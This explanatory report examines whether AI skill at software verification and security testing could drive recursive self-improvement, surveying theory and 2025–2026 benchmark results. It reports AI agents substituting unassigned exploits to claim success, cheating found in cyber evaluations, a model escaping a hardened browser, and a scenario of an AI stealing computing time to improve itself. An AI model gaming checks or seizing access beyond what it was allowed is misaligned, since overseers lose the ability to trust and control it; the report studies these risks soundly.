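# Whether human-level software verification and security testing would let AI systems improve themselves

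## The question, and what an AI system is made of

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI systems and the improved systems are better at making further improvements. Theorists have discussed it since the 1960s. It is now a practical question because AI systems can find flaws in software, test it and prove things about it at or near the level of human specialists, and because AI systems are themselves partly software. A system with those skills might apply them to its own implementation (everything that makes it run and everything that produced it) and so start RSI.

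AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude leads 26 per cent of its model research and development, under human supervision. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic has also written that recursive self-improvement (RSI) systems do not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

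Suppose a company has a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it finishes a task, and that this agent can find and fix a bug in any program. An engineer gives it the repository (the folder of source files and their history) for its own code. The agent finds a function that sometimes passes the model an entire old conversation when it should pass nothing. It fixes the function and runs the tests, and the engineer restarts the agent with the new code. The agent now wastes less of the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so it does slightly better on its next task, which may again be to work on its own repository.

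This case is ordinary. It leaves open whether the second repair would be any easier than the first, and whether the repository contains the parts that the system's ability mainly depends on.

### Ways of checking a program

Software verification means checking that a program does what it should. The faulty function illustrates the main methods. It takes a list of messages and a number n, and should return the last n messages. A programmer might write this in Python as `messages[-n:]`, which means "start n places from the end and take everything from there". This works for n = 3 but fails for n = 0, because minus zero is zero and position zero is the start of the list, so the function returns every message instead of none.

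In code review, a person or a model reads the code and looks for mistakes. A reviewer who has seen the minus-zero problem before will spot it at once, but another may miss it because the line looks right.

Testing means running the function on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A test with five messages and n = 3 passes. Only a test with n = 0 exposes the fault, and the tester has to think of trying that value.

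In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer chooses the inputs. It generates thousands of random lists and numbers, runs the function on each, and reports every crash and every result that breaks a stated rule, such as "never return more than n messages". It would probably try n = 0 within moments.

Formal verification covers all inputs. It starts from a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Here the specification would require that, for every list and every whole number n from zero upwards, the function returns the last n messages in their original order, or the whole list if it holds fewer than n. Somebody then writes a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. No such proof exists for the faulty line, because it doesn't meet the specification.

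Security testing looks for flaws in a program or across a network that an attacker could use. If the function also feeds a web page where visitors choose n, a visitor who enters 0 receives the entire conversation, including anything private in it. A security tester tries inputs like this and works out what an attacker could do with them.

The obvious repair is to count from the front of the list instead, with `messages[len(messages)-n:]`, where `len(messages)` is the number of messages. This handles zero correctly but has another bug. With five messages and n = 7, the starting position is minus two, so the function returns only the last two messages when it should return all five. This result violates the specification, but the fuzzer's rule doesn't catch it, because two is not more than seven. A program can therefore pass a check and still be wrong in a way the check doesn't cover.

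In this report, a "checker" is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes a "verifier", which guarantees that what it accepts is correct, from a "judge", such as a language model that grades answers, which gives no guarantee. Under the survey's definition, a system improves itself when it takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, and some checker has to define "better".

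### The parts of an AI system

The agent's repository holds only some of the parts that make the agent work. The list below covers all the parts of a present-day system and the people or processes that normally change them.

| Part | What it is | Who or what normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that determine how the neural network responds | A training run, which researchers design and start |
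| Scaffold | The ordinary code, prompts, tools and tests around the model that make it an agent | Software engineers, often with AI agents, and sometimes the agent itself |
| Serving code and kernels | The programs that run the model on AI chips and deliver its answers; a kernel carries out one heavy calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers | Performance engineers, with compilers and automatic search |
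| Training code | The programs that feed data to the network, measure its errors and adjust the weights | Researchers and engineers |
| Training data | The text, code, images and solved tasks from which the network learns | Data teams, paid contributors, and AI models that generate or filter examples |
| Chip design | The circuits of the processors on which everything else runs | Hardware engineers with design software; a change takes effect only after manufacture |

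The function that trims conversations is part of the scaffold. Chen and colleagues call the scaffold the "harness" and regard changes to it as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because an agent can read it, edit it and run it again within minutes. Unlike a better answer, these changes remain after the session ends, so the next edit builds on them.

Unlike code, weights are a very large file of numbers. No line in that file corresponds to a particular mistake, so engineers can't review and patch it as they would code. Developers who want the model to respond differently usually train it further. The file may also not be on the machine where the agent works, since many agents send text over a network to a model that runs elsewhere. The engineer who gave the agent "its own code" may well have given it everything except the weights.

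Better code is also only one way to improve an AI system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes three. In the first, AI produces better code and designs for the next generation, from training algorithms to chips. In the second, it produces better data. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from the results of its own search, while its design stayed fixed. The third is division of labour among many agents, where specialisation frees resources that the group can reinvest. Skill at checking software is most directly relevant to the first.

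### From Good's machine to a sustained loop

The idea that machines might improve machines is older than any of these parts in their present form. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

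The idea that the machine would alter itself, which Good did not state, came with the term "seed AI", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, claimed to have invented. Yudkowsky (1999) explained the term in an email, *Re: seed AI*, as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He expected a young seed AI to begin with small parts of itself for which its programmers had supplied clear measures of performance. Human creativity would drive development at first, and the AI's share of the work would grow in stages. He did not offer the idea as a shortcut, since a seed AI would gain from rewriting itself only once it had some intelligence to apply.

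The definition of RSI given at the outset covers both a program that rewrites itself and an AI that helps build its successor. Current practice is closer to the second. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Genewein and colleagues treat the "self" in RSI as purely structural, meaning only that the process feeds back into itself. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly read Good as describing technological development, in which people, AI agents, automatic checkers and computers may all play a part.

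Companies disagree about how much human involvement the term allows. The Los Angeles Times reported that some speak of RSI as soon as AI contributes anything to improving models, while others do so only when AI does the work fully autonomously. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change, loops in which an automatic check decides while people audit the results, and closed loops without human review. They reserve the name "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the standard by which they judge improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey concern the more modest goal of improving a system against a fixed external standard.

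One round of self-improvement also does not guarantee another. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, illustrated this with an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Running it on its own source code produces a faster compiler, but repeating the step produces the same compiler again, because the extra speed does not change which optimizations it can apply. He then imagined a compiler that never has time to try every optimization, so that extra speed lets it try more. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, the second brings the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8. Each pass adds a fifth of what the previous pass added, so the total never exceeds 25 per cent.

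The same sum works for any process of this kind. If the first gain is g, and each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, the total is

g + kg + k²g + … = g / (1 − k)

as long as k is below one. In the compiler's case g is 20 per cent and k is 0.2. If k is one or more, the sum has no upper limit.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where k was the average number of neutrons each neutron produced. While k was below one, the reaction levelled off each time the operators pulled the control rod out a little further, but when k reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes until they shut it down. Yudkowsky used the reactor as a simple example of the arithmetic and said explicitly that it was not evidence about AI, for which nobody had measured a comparable number.

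EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, came closer to self-improvement than a compiler does. It worked by rules of thumb that it could revise, including the ones it used for revising rules. It won a championship in a war game. Yudkowsky recounts that it then stalled because its changes to itself did not lead to enough new ones, and that Lenat could not push it further. Access to its own rules was not enough to keep it improving. Human-level ability alone would not guarantee continued improvement either. The computer scientist J. S. Hall pointed out that if people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI can build another equal, but it does not follow that either can improve without limit.

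### The argument in five premises

Good started from a machine that outdoes people at everything, which by definition includes designing machines. An argument from software verification starts from only one skill, at about the human level, so it needs further premises to reach the same conclusion.

1. **AI checks software at human level.** AI systems can review, test, attack and formally verify programs about as well as skilled people can.
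2. **The system's own implementation is software of that kind.** What holds for the trimming function holds for the rest of the system too, including the parts on which its ability depends.
3. **Whoever can check changes can find improvements.** A system can propose a great many changes cheaply, most of them useless, and keep those that pass. A reliable checker then turns guesses into progress.
4. **Improvements make further improvements easier.** Each round leaves the system better at the next round, by enough that the gains do not die away.
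5. **The system has, or can get, access to its implementation and to computing power.** It can read and replace the relevant parts, and it can run the experiments and the resulting system.

The third premise draws on a common view that good evaluation is scarce. Genewein and colleagues count the lack of fast, dependable ways to evaluate new systems among the most plausible practical barriers to RSI, and an AI that checks well might seem to remove that barrier. The philosopher David Chalmers has given a strong version of the fourth premise, which Yudkowsky quotes as the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. A developer can grant the access described in the fifth premise, as the engineer did with the repository, or the system can obtain it using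 the security skills described in the first premise. In one scenario that Yudkowsky describes, an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on many more computers.

Together, the first two premises would let a system check changes to itself. The third would let it find good changes, the fourth would turn one round of repairs into a repeating loop, and the fifth would let it put the changes into effect. If only the fourth fails, the system makes a real gain but then reaches a limit, as the compiler does. If only the fifth fails, the system produces sound proposals, and people decide what to do with them. If the second fails, the agent would have a tidier scaffold around a model that is no more capable than before.

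## How well AI systems test, attack and verify software

The first premise is that AI systems check software at human level. This could mean matching the median professional, an ordinary tester or proof engineer with some years of practice. It could also mean matching the best expert in the world, or matching a team with a budget and a deadline, in which case the measure is how much checking a given sum buys in a given time. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a system that finds simple flaws for a few dollars each would beat most teams on cost but still miss flaws that a very good researcher would notice.

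### From planted flaws to a "Critical" rating

In August 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. The systems combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. Together they found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, more than three quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. The average task cost about $152.

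A year later OpenAI was testing its models on much harder targets. On 1 September 2026 it rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
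- The model can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the system is supposed to prevent. A hardened system has protections that its owners have added beyond the usual ones. Few professional testers could meet either condition alone, so the threshold is closer to the level of the best expert than to that of the median professional.

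OpenAI based the rating on automatic benchmarks and on tests led by its experts. One benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be too high, because the model's training data probably covered some of the flaws. In one task Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led tests it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

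Irregular, an outside evaluator, had Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, in challenges that Irregular graded by difficulty. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the Easy challenges, 30 per cent of the Medium, 39 per cent of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent in each of the first three groups. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, which suggests that the grades don't track what is difficult for a model. Even so, its failure to solve any Elite challenge counts against any claim that it equals the best experts at everything.

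The Critical rating requires OpenAI to protect the model during development as well as after release. The safeguards must cover both misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of Astra, isolates the machines Astra works on, and monitors every session in which the model uses tools, with staff on call to stop it. A model of this class must also pass tests of its behaviour before employees may use it. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. Outside the company, only a small group of testers received the most advanced security functions at first. OpenAI rated the model below "High", the lower of its two thresholds, in AI self-improvement.

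### The Zero Energy network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "cyber ranges", simulated company networks, to measure how well a model can take over a whole network. AISI describes its earlier ranges as small and undefended, with the attacker starting with some access to the network. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to Digital Today. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. In a separate exercise, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program functioned without seeing its source code. AISI put the human time at about 12 hours. By mid-2026, models were already faster than a skilled professional on some tasks, though nobody was defending the networks they attacked.

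AISI designed its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder, and spent five months on it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started without a password for any of the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research network and gave it no further guidance.

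| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers took the results as support for a Critical rating of both models.

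Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no human or AI security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI calling this starting point "assumed compromise". The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies have. These last differences could have made the test either easier or harder than a real attack, since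 old equipment often gives an attacker an easier way in.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The results could understate what the models can do, because AISI did not try better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human partner.

Models are easy to compare with people on cost, since $168 pays for much less than a day of a professional tester's time. Comparing them with the best human attackers would require a cyber range with active defenders. It would also require checking closely how each model succeeded, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

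### Searching Firefox and the Linux kernel

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Its largest published test was a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating systems on Android phones and most cloud servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that cost $1.2 million, confirmed 948 flaws and wrote a patch for each. Any one of these flaws would let an ordinary user of a machine take complete control of it.

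Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that a first group of agents in the run selected about 7 per cent of the Linux kernel's more than 40 million lines to search, keeping the parts that matter for security and that ordinary users' programs can reach. A second group read this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724, or 74.7 per cent. Further agents then wrote exploits for the most promising flaws, and OpenAI grouped exploits that relied on the same mistake, which left 948. Business Today reports that 588 of these were previously unknown.

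Most of these steps include a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. An agent that claims to have found a flaw can run its exploit to see whether it gains control of the machine. This makes false claims easy to discard, so security testing is unusually well suited to AI. The test still has to match the claim. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successes, and human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agents had used a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI added an automatic check for this, and its security researchers still review every exploit and patch before anything goes to the Linux kernel's maintainers.

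The run cost $1,279 per exploit. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests have paid for an exploit of the same type. The comparison somewhat favors the AI system, because contest prizes reflect how rare such exploits are, and 948 exploits on sale at once would each sell for less. OpenAI's figure also covers only model use, not the salaries of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. But the contest prices are roughly 16 to 55 times higher, and these corrections are unlikely to close the gap, so the system did better than people by the standard of a team with a budget and a deadline.

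There is also some evidence on how AI systems compare with the best experts. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers counted 10 techniques they had never seen. Outside specialists in Linux kernel attacks did not recognize them either.

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high-severity. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, repeatable tests and proposed patches, and Mozilla soon began incorporating fixes.

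### What a search leaves behind

The numbers don't support the conclusion that Firefox and the Linux kernel are now nearly free of such flaws. GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox after years of fuzzing and human review, and after Mozilla had searched it with another AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers say in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that the AI analysis covered one critical group of flaws much more thoroughly than fuzzing had. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, confirmed that several generations of advanced models had already helped to harden the browser.

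The Linux kernel search followed the same pattern. When OpenAI ran the same system with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it produced exploits for 166 flaws instead of 948. The number of flaws found depends on the searcher as much as on the program, so by itself it is weak evidence of how many remain.

To estimate how many flaws a search misses, a tester must run it on a program whose flaws are already known. The share of those flaws that it finds is called its recall. On a benchmark of websites that the models had to test from outside, without the source code (a "black-box" test), GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 32 per cent.

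Repeating the search would help, but by less than simple arithmetic suggests. If every search found a random 40.3 per cent of the flaws, independently of the others, the share still hidden after k searches would be

0.597ᵏ

which is 36 per cent after two searches, 21 per cent after three and just under 1 per cent after nine. Real searches aren't independent. A model that overlooks a flaw once, because the flaw is of a kind it doesn't recognise, is likely to overlook it again. The 81 Firefox flaws had survived many searches for what was probably this reason. And even 1 per cent can matter, since an attacker may need only one flaw.

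Testers also can't try every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers, the ordinary size in a modern computer, has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

### Programs that come with a proof

Formal verification avoids this problem because a proof covers all inputs at once, but the proof is hard to write. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into an implementation, a specification and a proof, and uses linear search as an example. The implementation loops through a list until it finds a given value. The specification could require the program to return a position that holds the value, or to report failure only if the value is not in the list. The proof then needs a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop, such as "none of the items checked so far is the value". If the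 loop reaches the end of the list, this statement implies that the value is absent.

AlgoVeri uses the same algorithms as tasks in three languages. In Dafny and Verus (a tool for programs written in Rust), the author adds hints such as the statement about the loop, and an automatic solver works out the remaining logic. In Lean, the author usually has to construct the proof in much more detail, choosing each step from a very large number of possibilities. Lean's advantage is that a small program checks the finished proof, so a reader has to trust less software.

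In the Vericoding benchmark, which collects 12,504 specifications, a model must write both the code and the proof. In 2025, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. In the same year, the best model tested on Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, proved fewer than 5 per cent of its programs correct on the first try. These scores are a lower bound for the models of late 2026, which are much stronger. They also show that models learned to write correct programs well before they learned to prove them correct.

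Most of these benchmarks use small programs. *P³* (2026) compares seven earlier benchmarks and finds that all of them take their tasks from single functions or from code that people had already annotated for a solver. It adds Lean4Commit0, a benchmark that draws on real software libraries. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes its tasks from inside large Lean projects, where a proof may depend on dozens of definitions and earlier results from other files, so a model that can prove a sorting function correct may still fail on them.

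People also find large proofs hard. The team behind seL4, the core of a small operating system, spent about 20 person-years proving some 8,700 lines of code correct. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues also spent years developing CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation keeps the programs' meaning. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert to Lean in six weeks. This is the clearest case so far of AI producing a large verified system, and few human teams could have done it that fast. But the agents worked from the original, for which people had already decided what to prove and found a line of argument that worked. Those two steps take much of the effort in a new verification project.

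### When the specification is wrong

If a specification leaves something out, the proof can be perfect and the program useless. The function from the first section, which should return the last n messages of a conversation, makes a short example in Dafny:

```dafny
method LastMessages(msgs: seq<string>, n: nat)
  returns (r: seq<string>)
  ensures |r| <= n
  ensures forall m :: m in r ==> m in msgs
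{
  r := [];
}
```

The lines that begin with `ensures` are the specification. The first says that the result contains at most n messages, and the second that every message in it comes from the conversation. Both sound reasonable. The program ignores the conversation and always returns an empty list, yet Dafny accepts it, because an empty list has no more than n messages and none that come from elsewhere. A complete specification would state the result exactly:

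```dafny
  ensures r == if n <= |msgs| then msgs[|msgs| - n..] else msgs
```

With this line in place, Dafny rejects the empty list.

Experts make mistakes of this kind too, as happened with CompCert. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, in which they fed random programs to eleven compilers. All of them failed on some programs. The version of CompCert under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong translations, after about six years of processor time, which is strong evidence for the value of proof. But they had also found that CompCert had produced instructions for the PowerPC processor that contained a number too large for its field. The proof relied on a description of the processor that set no limit on that number, so the instructions were correct according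 to the description. Another program in the chain happened to reject the instructions.

An AI system that writes its own specification can make its task easier, even if no one intended this. On Verina, the best model of 2025 wrote an accurate and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. Researchers have begun to check specifications as well as programs, and *DafnyCert* (2026) proposes a way to certify how strong a Dafny specification is. Such a method can expose a specification that accepts an empty list, but it can't determine whether the specification should require the last n messages or the n most important ones, because that depends on what the user wants.

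Few people could write down everything that Firefox should do. Security testing mostly avoids this difficulty because its specification is short and everyone agrees on it: an ordinary user must not gain control of the machine.

### Which standard each kind of checking meets

AI systems do best when running a program or a proof checker can confirm their answer, and less well when a person first has to say what the program is meant to do. The table shows how the strongest published results stood at the end of 2026. Its entries for proof are less certain than those for security because the proof benchmarks include few direct comparisons with people.

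| Kind of checking | Median professional | Best expert | Team with a budget and a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exploitable flaws in source code | Met | Met in part: some new techniques, but no Elite challenge solved | Met by a wide margin, with people reviewing the results |
| Attacking a company network | Met where no security team responds | Not shown | Met on cost where no security team responds |
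| Testing websites without their source code | Unknown; the best model misses most flaws | Not shown | Unknown |
| Proving a short program against a given specification | Probably met in Dafny; less clear in Lean | Not shown | Probably met in Dafny |
| Proving a large system | Met for moving an existing proof to another language | Not shown for a new system | Met for moving an existing proof to another language |
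| Writing the specification | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

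## Changes whose correctness can be checked exactly

AI systems have shown the least skill at writing specifications, but some changes to a program don't need a new specification. If an engineer only wants a program to run faster, the old version serves as the specification, and the new version is correct if it gives the same output for every input. Several parts of an AI system can be changed this way, so the second and third premises are strongest for these changes. Those premises are that the system's implementation is partly software that it can check, and that a system that can check changes exactly can find improvements largely by guessing.

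### Guessing with a perfect checker

Suppose an AI system proposes changes to a program, a share p of its proposals are improvements, and a checker accepts every improvement and nothing else. Each proposal fails with probability 1 − p. If the proposals are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one is an improvement is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one proposal in a hundred is good, p is 0.01, and the chance of finding an improvement among 100 proposals is 63 per cent. With 300 proposals it is 95 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The failed proposals waste only the computing time needed to write and check them.

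A system can find a correct change by checking many proposals, without understanding why the change works. If each proposal independently has a small chance p of being correct, about 3/p proposals give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one correct change. A system whose proposals are a tenth as likely to be correct therefore needs ten times as many, which may still be affordable if each one costs a fraction of a cent.

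In practice p falls as the system uses up the easy improvements, and it is zero for any kind of change the system never proposes. The formula assumes a checker without errors, which self-rewriting agents rarely have.

### The old program as the specification

A new kernel is better than the old one if it gives the same outputs in less time. An equivalence check and a timing test are enough to establish this. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to write kernels, gives this as the reason kernels suit automatic search. The system scores each candidate on whether it compiles, whether its results match those of a reference version, and how much faster it runs.

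A compiler may, for example, replace multiplication by eight with a shift of every binary digit three places to the left, because many processors shift digits faster than they multiply. The two operations give the same result. In binary, 5 is 101, and shifting it gives 101000, which is 40. A checker doesn't need to try every number, because one algebraic rule covers them all.

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But engineers can write equivalence checkers for limited families of programs, such as those without loops or branches. Much of the heavy computation in AI is fairly close to such programs, since it repeats the same arithmetic over tables of known size.

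When a program works with fractions, a faster version may not give exactly the same outputs as the original. Computers store fractions to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the last digit. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so engineers accept results within a small tolerance, which somebody has to choose. Cryptographic code mostly works with whole numbers, which avoids the problem.

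### Random search with a proof at the end

When a web browser opens a secure connection, it does arithmetic on whole numbers that may be 255 binary digits long. An ordinary processor handles 64 digits at a time, so the browser's code must split each number into pieces. A single multiplication can then take more than a hundred instructions, and a mistake in one instruction could break the security of the connection.

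Fiat Cryptography generates this code from a mathematical description, along with a proof that the code computes the right result. It uses the proof checker Coq, now called Rocq. According to the survey *Formalization of security* (2026), routines from Fiat Cryptography have replaced unverified ones in BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library. All major browsers now use code that it generated. At first, the proof covered only a simple intermediate form of the code, which an ordinary compiler then translated into machine instructions. The compiler could introduce mistakes, and the resulting instructions ran more slowly than those experts wrote by hand.

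Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023), in *CryptOpt*, replaced the compiler with a random search:

1. CryptOpt generates a sequence of machine instructions for the calculation, choosing at random wherever there is more than one way to do it.
2. It makes one random change, either swapping an instruction for another that does the same job or moving an operation earlier or later.
3. It runs the old and new versions many times on the actual processor and compares their typical times.
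4. It keeps the new version unless it is slower, and goes back to step 2.
5. After 200,000 changes, an equivalence checker compares the fastest version with the code from Fiat Cryptography.

The checker works with symbols instead of numbers. For each program, it builds an expression for each output, such as *xy + z*, and simplifies it with algebraic rules. It accepts the two programs if their expressions match. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that the checker never accepts two programs that compute different results, so nobody has to trust the search. The check took 0.29 seconds for multiplication in Curve25519, a widely used standard, and about five minutes for the slowest function they tested.

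Across ten processors, the resulting code ran on average 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang. Generating and checking all 18 functions took 20 to 40 hours on each machine. CryptOpt roughly matched human experts, making one hand-optimised version of Curve25519 about 1 per cent faster and another about 1 per cent slower. On two recent generations of Intel processors, for which experts had not yet adapted their code, CryptOpt produced the fastest known versions of some functions.

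CryptOpt achieved this without a language model, but its designers made the search much easier by allowing only changes that should preserve the result, so it only had to look for faster code. Kuepper and colleagues also tried using STOKE, an older optimiser that makes arbitrary changes, to generate the functions from scratch. It found no correct code in more than three days.

Multiplication in Curve25519 takes about 173 instructions. If each could be any of 50 instructions, there would be about 10²⁹⁴ possible sequences, and too few of them would be correct for random guessing to find one in any feasible number of tries. Even a perfect checker is therefore useful only with a source of reasonably good guesses. A language model could supply them, and nobody would have to trust the model if the checker were proven correct.

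### Kernels for training Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models in this way. An engineer supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, the code that scores each candidate. Google's Gemini models then propose edits, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to programs that compute on encrypted data, explains that only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. The next prompts draw on these programs, so later edits start from better code.

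One of AlphaEvolve's first targets was a kernel that multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers, during the training of Gemini. The kernel cuts the matrices into smaller tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends too long moving data, and if they are too large, they don't fit in its fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, so the kernel needs a rule for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

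The search could not alter the multiplication itself. According to the system's 2025 white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, this kept the kernel correct "by construction", so the evaluator only had to measure speed. Google collected table shapes from real use and ran the candidates on its own AI chips (TPUs). It used half of the shapes for the search and the other half to test whether the new rule also worked on shapes the search had not used.

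The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's whole training run by 1 per cent. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one probably took up only about 5 per cent of the original training time, which limited the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that optimising the kernel took days of automatic experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, while the white paper puts the earlier effort at several months.

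A second kernel, FlashAttention, required more checking. It computes attention, the central calculation in most language models. AlphaEvolve edited the code that a compiler had generated for it, and the final version was 32 per cent faster. The evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, which does not prove correctness. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

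AI systems with human-level skill at verification could take over that last step and apply it to every promising candidate instead of only the winner. In CryptOpt, people had to write the proof that the checker was sound. An AI system that could write such proofs would extend exact checking to programs without a ready-made checker. In all these cases, AI at most proposed changes, while conventional tools or people decided whether they were correct.

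### Circuits for AMD and OpenAI

Chip designers describe circuits in code, which design software turns into a physical layout. An AI system can therefore rewrite a circuit much as it rewrites a program. Checking that two circuits are equivalent is easier than checking two programs in general, because a circuit has a fixed number of inputs and memory cells. Chip companies have long used tools for checking equivalence.

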